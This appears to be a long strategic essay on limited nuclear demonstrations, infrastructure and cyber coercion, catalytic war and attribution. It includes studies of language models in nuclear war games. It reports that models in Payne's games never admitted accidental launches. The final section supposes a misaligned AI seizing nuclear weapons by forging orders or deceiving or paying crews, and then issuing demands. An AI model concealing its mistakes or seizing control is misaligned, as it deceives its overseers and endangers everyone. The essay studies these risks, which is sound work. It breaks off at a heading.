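Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. All three developers have since replaced the models he used. His most useful finding may be that none of the models admitted it when they fired by mistake, because the scoring explains this less well than his other findings. A side that wants to avoid a larger war has an obvious reason to admit such an accident.

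### Answers without an opponent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models single questions instead of having them play out a war. It used 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, varied the country that the model was advising, and added sentences about threats to that country's survival. It asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

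Just over half of the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, each model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of the answers recommended one of the two nuclear options, almost always the threat. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

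The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The country affected the answers more than the added sentences did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real doctrine, since a quarter of the explanations that the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

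Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which allows a rough comparison. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its benchmark answers. Repetition explains part of the gap, because a 2 per cent chance on each turn would give about a 28 per cent chance of at least one use over 16 turns, the average length of a game. The scoring, the deadlines and a hostile opponent probably explain much of the rest.

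Two studies from 2024 had already raised some of these concerns. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found sudden, unpredictable escalation, with nuclear use in rare cases. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Neither of the newer studies includes such a comparison with humans, but Lamparth and colleagues' game had no nuclear options.

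### Does a limited strike end the contest or raise it?

In the human games whose course is known, a limited strike did not make the other side give in. The closest to success was a temporary pause in Proud Prophet, when the front stabilized after both sides had fired small nuclear weapons. Payne's models did not concede either, though his rules penalized conceding. The benchmark did not test whether a strike would make an opponent concede, because each question ended with the model's recommendation and no opponent replied.

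The games are much less consistent about how far the fighting would then go. Proud Prophet ended in general nuclear war. The Obama-era deputies kept their reply conventional, and the game in which players struck Belarus with nuclear weapons stopped before Russia could respond. Only one of Payne's models deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. In two other games, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, but an accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

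Some simulations with language models produce more restraint. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes hundreds of runs of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a larger war in 2035 involving China, Russia and the United States. Sides usually used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their survival was at stake. Nuclear use mostly stayed limited, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining amid severe damage.

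Keay notes that nuclear use also seemed most plausible at that point in his exercises with human players. This agreement is limited evidence, because he had given the model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games. The training text for Payne's models also included a good deal of Cold War strategy. A model whose moves resemble those of human players may be repeating what strategists have written about limited nuclear war rather than providing new evidence of how one would end.

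## Attacks on infrastructure as non-nuclear demonstrations

To frighten an opponent without using nuclear weapons, a government can black out a town or burn part of a refinery and let the opponent infer what similar attacks across the country would do. Power, fuel, water and communications suit this purpose because an attacker can damage a small part of a system and threaten the rest. Unlike nuclear demonstrations, such attacks have happened, several since 2025, but it is often hard to tell whether the attackers meant them as demonstrations.

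### A sample of harm or a siege

A demonstration strike leaves most of the infrastructure working. The attacker says what it wants, then pauses so the target can comply. In a campaign to wear a country down, the attacker keeps striking and relies on the accumulated damage.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply since October 2022 belong to the second kind. UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* cites a count of 5,796 strikes by February 2026. At the worst point of that winter, the conventional power stations still available could produce 10.5 to 12 gigawatts, while peak demand was about 18. The grid kept working because crews repaired it quickly and had spare equipment. RUSI's *Testing Europe's Resolve* adds that Ukraine has decentralized its heating, water and electricity systems.

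A long campaign against a power grid gradually weakens the threat of more strikes, since people who have got through four winters of power cuts have less to fear from a fifth. The attacker can still threaten something worse. In Censor.NET's *Energy blackmail*, Ukrainian military intelligence claims that Russia was considering strikes on the substations serving Ukraine's nuclear power plants, to force Kyiv to accept its terms for peace. Ukrainian intelligence, a party to the war, inferred that purpose partly from Russian reconnaissance of ten sites.

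The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 1996 that bombing coerces an enemy by preventing its army from achieving its aims, and seldom by making civilians suffer. Sutherland (2016), in *Applying Robert A. Pape's Denial Strategy to Computer Warfare*, starts from this theory to study computer attacks. If Pape is right, a demonstration attack that makes civilians suffer is a weak threat, even if the attacker explains it clearly.

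### Blackouts in Ukraine and a near miss in Poland

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for up to six hours. On 17 December 2016 another attack shut down a substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's power for about an hour. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks.

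Nobody issued a demand with either blackout. Analysts have suggested that the first was a warning to Kyiv, revenge for the sabotage of power lines to Crimea a month earlier, or practice for a larger attack. If it was a warning, Kyiv had no way of knowing how to respond. Kyiv restored the power and did not change any policy that Moscow is known to have wanted changed.

In late December 2025 hackers disrupted about 30 sites in the Polish power system, including heat-and-power plants and the systems that manage wind and solar output. They broke some equipment beyond repair but did not cause a blackout. The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos blamed, with medium confidence, a Russian state group that overlaps with Sandworm, which is usually blamed for the Ukrainian blackouts. Dragos thought the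 attack looked rushed and could not tell whether the hackers had tried to operate the equipment or only to cut its communications. The Polish government therefore had to guess whether the attack was a restrained warning or a failed attempt to cause a blackout.

### Abqaiq, 2019

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil-processing plant at Abqaiq and the oilfield at Khurais. The attack cut production by about 5.7 million barrels a day, roughly half of Saudi output and 5 per cent of the world's supply, and killed nobody. The state oil company restored most of the lost production within weeks.

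The Houthis, the movement Saudi Arabia was fighting in Yemen, claimed the attack, and six days later they offered to stop attacking Saudi Arabia if it stopped bombing Yemen. Washington, Riyadh and several European governments held Iran responsible, which Iran denied. Iran's purpose, if it was responsible, has to be inferred from the circumstances. The United States had been trying since May to end Iranian oil exports, and President Hassan Rouhani had warned in 2018 that if Iran could not export oil, nobody else in the Gulf would.

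Donald Trump responded with more sanctions and sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia, but did not bomb Iran. The Saudis opened indirect talks with the Houthis that autumn and reportedly made tentative approaches to Tehran. If Iran was responsible, the attack probably influenced Saudi Arabia, the exposed ally, more than the United States, which was imposing the sanctions. Iran's denial made American retaliation harder to justify, but it also prevented Iran from openly offering to stop in return for sanctions relief.

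### Al Udeid, 2025

Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, on 23 June 2025 had a military target. It belongs here because it is the nearest recent equivalent of an announced, almost harmless warning shot. The United States had struck three Iranian nuclear sites the day before, two with bombers and the third with cruise missiles from a submarine. In Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report* (2025), an Iranian official says that Iran fired one missile for each American bomb. The figures match: Axios' *No casualties reported after Iran missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar* (2025) counts 14 missiles, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June* counts 14 of the largest bombs. (The comparison leaves out the cruise missiles.)

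Iran warned Qatar beforehand, and Qatar told Washington. Russia had similarly notified the United States before launching its Oreshnik missile in 2024. Early reports said that air defences had stopped every missile aimed at the base, but the Pentagon later acknowledged that one had hit the base, apparently without serious damage.

Trump had threatened to answer any retaliation with far greater force, but according to CBS News, he called the attack "very weak", thanked Iran for the "early notice" and announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran within hours. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Iran was trying both to restore deterrence and to prevent further escalation. It clearly did better at preventing escalation. A White House official told Axios that Trump already wanted to end the war, so the missiles probably did not persuade him to, but they did so little harm that he could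 easily stop.

Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. Nobody can show that Iran's mild response in 2025 encouraged them, but it had given them little reason to fear the next one. NATO's planners objected to a harmless nuclear shot for the same reason.

### Bridges and power plants in the Iran war of 2026

That war began on 28 February 2026, and Iran soon all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. On 18 March Israel bombed Iran's main gas field, and Iran retaliated the same day by attacking Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas-export centre. The damage there is expected to take years to repair, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump threatens Iran with power plant strikes over Hormuz oil blockade*.

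Three days later Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants, "starting with the biggest one first", unless it reopened the strait within 48 hours. Iran replied that it would attack American-linked energy and desalination plants across the region, and the attack on Ras Laffan had shown that it could. Trump then postponed the strikes, citing good talks. The Week's *Trump, Iran trade threats on oil, energy targets* notes that the Gulf states desalinate nearly all their drinking water. It also quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, defending the ultimatum: "Sometimes you have to escalate to de-escalate". American officials had coined the phrase "escalate to de-escalate" to describe Russia's supposed nuclear strategy.

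On 2 April the United States destroyed the B1 bridge between Tehran and Karaj. Of all these cases, this one best fits the definition of a demonstration. The target was famous, and JNS's *Trump vows more Iran strikes after bridge attack* (2026) reports that Trump published film of the collapse, urged Iran to make a deal and promised "much more to follow". He named other bridges and then power plants as the next targets. Iranian state media responded that bridges across the region were now legitimate targets.

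Ynet's *Trump reveals final deadline for Iran before wiping out energy grid* reports that Trump set a new deadline of 7 April and that Iranian leaders scornfully rejected it. On 8 April the two governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire mediated by Pakistan. The timing suggests that the threat helped, but Iran had already endured more than five weeks of bombing, rejected Pakistan's draft and proposed ten points of its own. Washington was also under pressure from oil prices and from Iran's threat to the Gulf.

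Destroying one bridge may have helped to obtain the truce, but it did not secure the free passage through the strait that Trump had demanded. Fighting resumed on 8 July, and ten days later International Business Times' *US-Iran Strikes Now Target Power, Water Facilities. Peace Hopes Recede* (2026) described attacks on infrastructure by both sides. On 22 July Trump was again threatening bridges and power plants, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Warns Iran* (2026). In November, according to The New Arab's *Trump says highly unlikely to resume Iran war if talks progress*, he mentioned 38 bridges that American forces could destroy in an hour, while ships were still coming under attack in and around the strait.

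### Volt Typhoon

Hackers can also gain access to an opponent's utilities and do nothing with it for years. In February 2024 American agencies and their foreign partners warned about a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon in CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The Washington Times (2026) lists communications, energy, transport and water as the main sectors affected, on the American mainland and on Guam. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt or destroy these systems in a major crisis or war. China denies involvement.

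There has been no blackout and no demand. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could use its access for coercion by cutting power to a few American cities and threatening to do the same elsewhere unless Washington stayed out. It could equally use the access to affect the fighting by delaying troops and supplies on their way to the Pacific, and the secrecy fits this purpose better.

The discovery has still made the access a kind of threat. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks about the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning about Taiwan. Beijing has not publicly used the access as a bargaining chip. Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, expected Xi Jinping to raise Taiwan but not the hackers with Trump in Beijing that May, and wanted Trump to bring up the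 hackers himself. The Washington Times wrote that month that Chinese cyberattacks had continued with little or no American response.

### Why cyber attacks make poor threats

*Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (Libicki, 2009), an early study from the research institute RAND, identified the main difficulties: attackers in cyberspace can easily hide who they are, damage is hard to predict or even to understand afterwards, and attacks "deplete themselves quickly".

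Libicki returned to the problem in *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities* (2013), a report for the Pentagon on whether the United States could deter enemies by showing what its hackers could do. As ClearanceJobs (2013) summarizes it, such a display has to convey that the state has the capability, that it might use it in particular circumstances, and that this would really hurt. Cyber weapons are harder to display than missiles because each works only against systems with particular flaws. The most obvious demonstration is to break into the opponent's network and leave a message, but this does not prove that the intruder can damage anything, and it shows the opponent where to look for the flaw. Once engineers have repaired it, the intruder may have nothing left to threaten with. A state that fires one nuclear warhead can still threaten to use the others, because the target has no comparable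 way to protect its cities.

Libicki concluded that brandishing cyberattack capabilities was no panacea and could backfire if the other side misread it. In *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* (Libicki, 2018), he accepted that the possibility of American cyber reprisals would deter other countries somewhat, as long as they knew the United States was good at such attacks. He was more doubtful that advertising the capability would add much.

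The damage can also spread well beyond what the sender intended. In June 2017, malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at about 10 billion dollars. Western governments attributed the malware to Russian military intelligence. A sender that wants to frighten only one government, and only to a limited degree, cannot easily accept that risk.

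In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) tested cyber operations against the usual requirements of coercion. They found cyber power of limited use alone but more useful alongside other instruments. Of six coercive strategies, they thought states could succeed with three: wearing the enemy down, disabling its forces and cutting off its leaders. They expected the strategies a demonstration depends on, which are intimidation, punishment and the manipulation of risk, to fail. They also warned that these obstacles to coercion might lead states to reconsider the norm against attacking civilian infrastructure. In *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2023), they argued that scholars have borrowed too much from nuclear theory, with its emphasis on punishment, and that states can deter some attacks by making them less likely to succeed.

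Lonergan (2022) describes Michael Fischerkeller's view that rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact and gradually reach a tacit understanding of what is acceptable. Amid that much activity, a single intrusion meant as a warning may not stand out, and the target could easily mistake it for ordinary spying or crime.

A British case shows how little notice such an attack can attract. In July 2026, hackers whom officials linked to Iran knocked a small power generator offline for four days. According to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026), a coordinated attack hit more than 30 American water utilities around the same time. The British public learned about the generator only in late August, from a newspaper. In TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline*, a government spokesperson says that the wider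 energy system was never at risk. Nobody published a demand. If the attack was meant as a message, the government could keep it quiet and then play it down.

### Damage that the sender can undo

The best argument for cyber coercion is that the sender can assure the target of an immediate benefit from complying. A sender that has locked a utility's computers can hand over the decryption key, while a government that has bombed a bridge can only promise not to bomb another.

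Criminals make a living this way. In May 2021 a gang locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American east coast, and the company shut the pipeline down. It paid about 4.4 million dollars within roughly a day. The demand was clear and affordable, and the gang had a reputation to protect, since future victims would pay only if earlier ones had got their data back. (The gang's tool worked so slowly that the company relied largely on its own backups.)

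A government that gives way to a rival state risks more than money. Ending an outage also does not remove the intruder. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, told The Record that many smaller utilities, especially in the water sector, will probably never be able to find and remove Volt Typhoon. If Washington made a concession and Beijing promised to withdraw its hackers, neither the utilities nor the government could fully check that they had gone. Reversible damage is also less frightening, since most governments can tolerate a blackout they expect to end by evening.

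### Compared with a nuclear demonstration

| | Nuclear demonstration | Cyber attack on infrastructure | Open attack with bombs or missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of message | Impossible to overlook, but the sender must still state a demand | Easy to miss or to mistake for crime; sender often hidden | Easy to notice; clear if the sender admits it and states a demand |
| Certainty of effect | High if the weapon works | Low: it may fail or spread | Fairly high, unless defences intercept it |
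| Reversibility | Little physical damage, but a lasting precedent | Often high, though hidden access may remain | Low: repairs can take years |
| Pressure to retaliate | Probably very high | Low in the known cases | Low after Al Udeid, immediate after the attack on Iran's gas field |

A nuclear explosion over empty sea might do less physical harm than a six-hour blackout, but it would irreversibly end more than eighty years without nuclear use in war. This makes it a stronger signal and harder for the target to ignore. No president could easily dismiss a nuclear explosion as "very weak," as Trump did with 14 missiles.

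Pressure to retaliate for cyber attacks is low partly because they have done so little damage so far. A midwinter blackout that killed hospital patients would be much harder to play down, and the nuclear powers have not promised to keep their response conventional. The Pentagon's 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* included large non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure among the extreme circumstances in which the United States might consider using nuclear weapons. Some of the nuclear-force sites that Russia's declared policy covers may share a power grid with nearby towns, so hackers who meant only to cut power to a city could appear to be preparing a disarming strike.

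## Strikes of unknown or mistaken origin and wars started by a third party

A government that fires a nuclear warning shot wants its opponent to know who fired it. Someone trying to start a war between two other countries would want to hide that. An accident or a stolen weapon could cause the same confusion without anyone intending it.

### Catalytic war

Around 1960 strategists worried about catalytic war, named after the chemical catalyst, which speeds up a reaction but is unchanged by it. *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018) describes Herman Kahn's version, in which a small nuclear state would set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other, suffer the least damage and end up relatively stronger. Americans mostly had China in mind. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) formally analyzes a war in which a third party attacks one nuclear power,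 the victim blames the other, and the two then retaliate against each other.

Novelists had already imagined a third party starting a nuclear war. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) summarizes the plot of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, in which Albania bombs Naples, a bomb of unknown origin hits Tel Aviv, and Egypt bombs Washington. The Americans retaliate against Russia because the Egyptians flew Russian-made aircraft. Schelling thought the plot made starting a war look too easy. Since somebody still has to decide to fight after an accident, he wanted to make that decision less hurried.

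Most strategists came to regard catalytic war as unworkable. If either superpower discovered the plot, it would destroy the plotter, and no likely gain justified that risk. As the American and Soviet arsenals grew, the fear of China faded. A small nuclear state would also struggle to provoke immediate retaliation, because the first attack should be large and it has few weapons to spare. A single bomb gives the victim time to find out who sent it.

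The fear returned after the Soviet Union collapsed and more states, and possibly terrorist groups, seemed able to get nuclear weapons. The main objection to the original idea does not apply to a group with no territory, because such a group has less to lose from discovery.

### South Africa's plan to draw in the United States

Scholars now also use "catalytic" for almost the reverse idea, in which a weak state hints at nuclear use to get a powerful friend to help it. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this a catalytic posture. The two senses overlap in Time's *Nuclear Proliferation*, which describes a catalytic attack as a nuclear strike by a small power meant to force a bigger power to defend it.

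South Africa had the most explicit plan of this kind. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, the apartheid government developed a three-stage strategy in 1978 because it feared that Soviet-backed forces would invade South Africa or Namibia, which it then controlled:

1. In normal times it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
2. If an invasion threatened, it would tell the United States and perhaps other Western governments about them in private.
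3. If they still did not help, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one underground.

According to *South Africa and weapons of mass destruction*, a test in the Kalahari desert was supposed to lead Moscow to threaten a dangerous confrontation unless someone restrained South Africa, and Washington would then have to intervene and seek an end to the war in Angola. Jeremy Shearar, a former South African ambassador to the United Nations, recalled a simpler version, in which the West would pledge support to prevent the test. The defence minister, Magnus Malan, approved the first official statement of the strategy only in November 1986.

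Like Yitzhak Yaakov's 1967 idea, the plan suited a state with a few bombs, because South Africa needed only to worry its friends, not to persuade an invading army that it would fight a nuclear war.

But an earlier episode suggests that the friends might have responded differently. By August 1977 South Africa had built a device and prepared test shafts in the Kalahari. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, it had not yet made enough enriched uranium, so it planned a "cold" test with a core of depleted uranium, which cannot explode. A Soviet satellite found the site, and Moscow told Washington. Both then joined several European governments in pressing South Africa to stop, and it did. A South African officer who spied for Moscow claimed that in 1976 Soviet officials had considered attacking the enrichment plant and had asked for American help, which Washington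 refused.

South Africa went on to build six bombs. It dismantled them from 1989, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and Namibia was becoming independent. South Africa never carried out the second or third stage, so nobody knows whether Washington would have sent help, imposed more sanctions or done both.

### How investigators trace a nuclear explosion

Finding out who carried out a nuclear strike involves several kinds of evidence, which arrive at very different speeds.

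| Evidence | What analysts can learn from it | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Where a missile took off and roughly where it is heading | About a minute |
| Radar | The missile's path, likely target and number of warheads | Minutes, once the missile rises above the horizon |
| Light sensors on satellites | The time, place and rough yield of an explosion in the open air | Seconds |
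| Seismic and sound stations | The place and strength of an explosion | Minutes to several hours |
| Radioactive debris | Whether the weapon used uranium or plutonium, and clues to its design and maker | Days to weeks |
| Intercepts, agents and documents | Who gave the order | Days to years, or never |

Analysts first look for a launch. A rocket's exhaust is hot enough for satellites to detect, and the launch point usually identifies the country. If a missile rises from a known silo field in Siberia, analysts have strong reason to suspect Russia before the warhead lands.

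The second step is to locate the explosion. Seismic waves cross the globe in about 20 minutes. Sound takes close to an hour to travel 5,000 kilometres through water, and more than four hours through air. Analysts can use these signals to establish that a nuclear explosion happened and how big it was, but not who owned the bomb.

Debris is the main physical evidence of whose weapon exploded. Aircraft collect particles and gases downwind, and chemists measure the proportions of different isotopes (forms of an element with different weights), which depend on how the maker produced the material and built the weapon. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up traces on 3 September, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. After North Korea's first test in 2006, the United States took a week to confirm from air samples that the explosion had been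 nuclear.

Laboratories now work faster, but they still need samples to compare the debris with. Without a sample from a suspect country, they may be able to rule out other suspects but not prove that this one was responsible. A match identifies who made the material, but not necessarily who used it, because the maker may have sold or lost it.

The last step, finding out who gave the order, depends on intelligence. Physical evidence alone cannot settle it.

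How hard it is to identify the attacker depends largely on how the bomb arrives. A bomb delivered by truck or by a ship in harbour involves no launch to detect, so investigators have to start with debris, port records and surveillance film. A low-flying cruise missile can also escape notice until it explodes. Infrared sensors detect a submarine-launched missile at once, but it rises from open sea where several navies may be patrolling. British and American submarines carry the same Trident missile, so its exhaust would not show which country had fired it. The owner of a land-based launcher is the easiest to identify, but would be the wrong suspect if someone else had seized the launcher.

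### The flash of 22 September 1979

The Vela flash shows how long an investigation can last when nobody claims an explosion. On 22 September 1979, Vela 6911, an American satellite built to spot nuclear tests, recorded a double flash. A nuclear explosion in the air produces such a flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. According to the National Security Archive (2006), the signal seemed to come from an area 3,000 miles across, covering parts of the South Atlantic and Indian Oceans.

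*New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) published the findings of a CIA-sponsored scientific panel, which concluded in October 1979 that the flash detected by the satellite was probably a nuclear test. A larger White House panel under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer, thought a test unlikely. The satellite's two light sensors had recorded different brightnesses, and a small meteoroid hitting the satellite might have produced a similar signal. Air force planes searched for weeks without finding debris. History News Network reports that in 1980, after more evidence had emerged, a senior intelligence official dismissed the White House study as a "whitewash" shaped by political considerations.

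President Jimmy Carter seems to have disagreed with his own panel. His diary for 27 February 1980, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, records a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb at sea near southern Africa. According to the Ditsong Museums of South Africa's *The Vela Incident*, the CIA estimated a 90 per cent probability that the flash was nuclear. A 2017 study by Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright, described in Space.com's *The Vela Incident*, also found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion.

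Establishing who was responsible was harder still. In December 1979 the intelligence agencies considered a secret test by South Africa, Israel, India or Pakistan, or by South Africa and Israel together. The Wilson Center's copy of the *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum* (1979) also discusses an accident and includes the Defense Intelligence Agency's suggestion that Moscow might have had reasons to cheat on its treaty obligations. An archive summary of another copy says the memorandum concluded that the flash was a nuclear explosion. That overstates the memorandum's value as evidence, because it assumed a nuclear explosion on the National Security Council's instructions.

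Most of the later evidence favours an Israeli test, possibly with South African help, but no government has admitted it and the US government has never officially settled the matter. Governments today have more sensors, so they would probably agree sooner that a similar flash was nuclear, but they could still struggle to identify who owned a bomb that exploded over a remote ocean. The Carter administration could tolerate the uncertainty because the flash had killed nobody and an official finding against Israel would have caused the administration serious trouble. A government that had lost a city would want an answer much more urgently.

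### Blaming the wrong state, or the wrong person

In Kahn's scenario the victim blames the wrong country. Investigators can correct this mistake with physical evidence, such as debris that does not match the suspect's plutonium. But a victim can also identify the launcher correctly and be wrong about who ordered the launch. Better satellites do not correct this second mistake, and may make the victim more confident in it.

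Schelling found a good illustration in Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, in which an American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union without the president's approval. Moscow knows the bombers are American, and the American government has very little time to convince Soviet leaders that it did not order the attack. When Soviet forces shot down the U-2 over Cuba in 1962, Washington knew the missile was Soviet but did not know that Moscow had not authorized the launch.

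A denial alone is weak evidence, since a government that had ordered the strike would probably deny it too. A suspected government needs to do something that a guilty one would avoid, such as letting foreign officers visit its bases or keeping its other missiles visibly unready. Schelling suggested keeping observers available to go wherever the host country invited them and report home. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war, though such a message is more believable if it arrives before the warhead lands.

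In a non-nuclear case on 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. Pakistan tracked it and knew where it had come from. India did not publicly admit the mistake for two days, and Pakistan did not retaliate. Restraint would have been harder if the missile had exploded or been launched during a war.

### Why a small strike leaves time

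Schelling argued that false alarms are dangerous only if striking first brings a great advantage. He wrote that a government can wait for better evidence "if there is no advantage in striking an hour sooner." One warhead cannot destroy a large arsenal spread among submarines, silos and aircraft, so the victim can retaliate a week later almost as well as immediately.

The following numbers are illustrative. Let p be the probability that the suspected state is guilty, B the benefit of retaliating now instead of after an investigation if it is, and C the cost of attacking it if it is innocent. Immediate retaliation makes sense only if

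p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C).

C, the harm from retaliating against an innocent nuclear power, can be set at 100 because that power would hit back. B is the benefit of retaliating at once if the suspect is guilty. After a single explosion, waiting does little harm, so B might be 5, and the government should be at least 95 per cent sure of the suspect's guilt before it retaliates. If hundreds of warheads were about to destroy most of its missiles, B might be 200, and the government could have reason to retaliate when it is only 33 per cent sure.

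Stanislav Petrov reasoned in a similar way on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet computer reported an American missile launch. Never Was' *How to Turn the Cold War Hot* (2020) recounts that he judged it a false alarm because the United States would not attack with one missile. The computer then reported four more, still far too few. This reasoning protects against a false report of a small attack, but it could also lead an officer to dismiss a real demonstration strike until the warhead exploded.

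Some small strikes leave much less time to investigate. A bomb on a capital could kill the people who have to decide how to respond, and a burst in space could damage the satellites that investigators need. A country with a small arsenal in a few known places may also fear that the first explosion begins a disarming attack. Public anger adds pressure to name a culprit quickly, but it does not make delay militarily dangerous.

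### False warnings and AI

Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that a third party no longer needs nuclear weapons to start a catalytic war. He widens the definition to include a false alarm that makes one nuclear state believe another is about to attack it. Terrorists, criminals or hackers working for a government could use AI to forge evidence, flood social media or interfere with warning systems. They might deceive both sides at once, so that each blamed the other. He lists four conditions that would make this easier: information overload, more automation in nuclear command systems, disinformation, and more nuclear rivals.

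In one fictional scenario from Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, published by the Modern War Institute, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of a rival's commanders plotting a first strike. The hackers leak it into the AI-assisted intelligence system of a third state, which attacks the rival. In another, false satellite images show mobile missile launchers on the move during a crisis. Johnson acknowledges that the second deception might fail if software detected the forgery or the accused state privately reassured its opponent.

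His real example is much milder. In 2016 a false news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defence ministry then called the story fictitious. It is alarming that a cabinet minister was fooled so easily, but posting an angry tweet is a much smaller step than ordering a nuclear launch.

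Johnson developed the argument in his 2023 book *AI and the Bomb*. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) calls it the most important recent book on preventing nuclear war and quotes its conclusion that deterrence based on rational calculation is becoming untenable. Sceptics reply that leaders have strong reasons to wait, especially after a single explosion. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in practice since 1945, and wants scenario writers to consider how politically difficult it is to cross the nuclear threshold. This criticism applies to Johnson's scenarios, because his leaders launch on evidence that real leaders would have good reason to check.

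Past false alarms support the sceptics. On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert. But such alarms eventually proved false when nothing exploded. After a real explosion of unknown origin, as after the accidents in Payne's simulated crises, the victim would have to decide whether anyone had intended it. The deceptions Johnson describes would be most dangerous then, because forged evidence could lead the victim to blame someone before the laboratories had finished their work.

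Even a government that decides to wait will probably raise the readiness of its forces. Hayes points out that after a terrorist nuclear attack, each nuclear state would act partly on its guesses about how the others would interpret its moves, and could easily guess wrong. Schelling foresaw that such an alert would also be hard to end. The side that relaxed first would be exposed to attack, so the two sides would have to agree on how to stand down together.

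## How governments would read a limited nuclear strike by an AI

Suppose a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, gains control of a few nuclear weapons. It sends several governments a demand, fires one weapon where the blast kills few people or none, and then threatens to fire more unless they comply.

No AI has carried out a nuclear strike, so most arguments about how governments would respond to one rely on theories developed for states. The evidence covers only parts of the problem and consists of one real attack by AI agents, on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and a few crisis exercises, none of which seems to have included a nuclear strike by an AI.

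### How far this is from present arrangements

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Singer adds that an American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

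These promises cover only the control that governments choose to hand over. A misaligned AI would have to take control without permission, perhaps by forging orders that crews accepted or by deceiving or paying people with access to the weapons. The promises do not prevent this, but it would be very difficult, and nobody has shown that a current system could do it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) still treats a conflict under human control as the likely form of a nuclear war.

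### Would governments believe that an AI had fired?

The AI could announce the time and place of its strike beforehand. That would prove that whoever sent the message controlled the weapon, but a general or a hacker posing as an AI could do the same. The AI could also solve problems faster than any human could, which would show that the sender had a capable AI but not that the AI was acting on its own.

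If the missile was launched from a known base, other governments would suspect the government that owned the launcher. That government would say it had lost control, but a government attempting nuclear blackmail would say the same to avoid blame.

The government that owned the weapons might also be slow to admit that its own AI had taken control of them. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes an exercise in which criminals exploited an AI model whose developer had public backing from the state, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of government. That exercise concerned misuse by people, but losing nuclear weapons to an AI would be a far more embarrassing failure to admit.

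### The attack on Hugging Face

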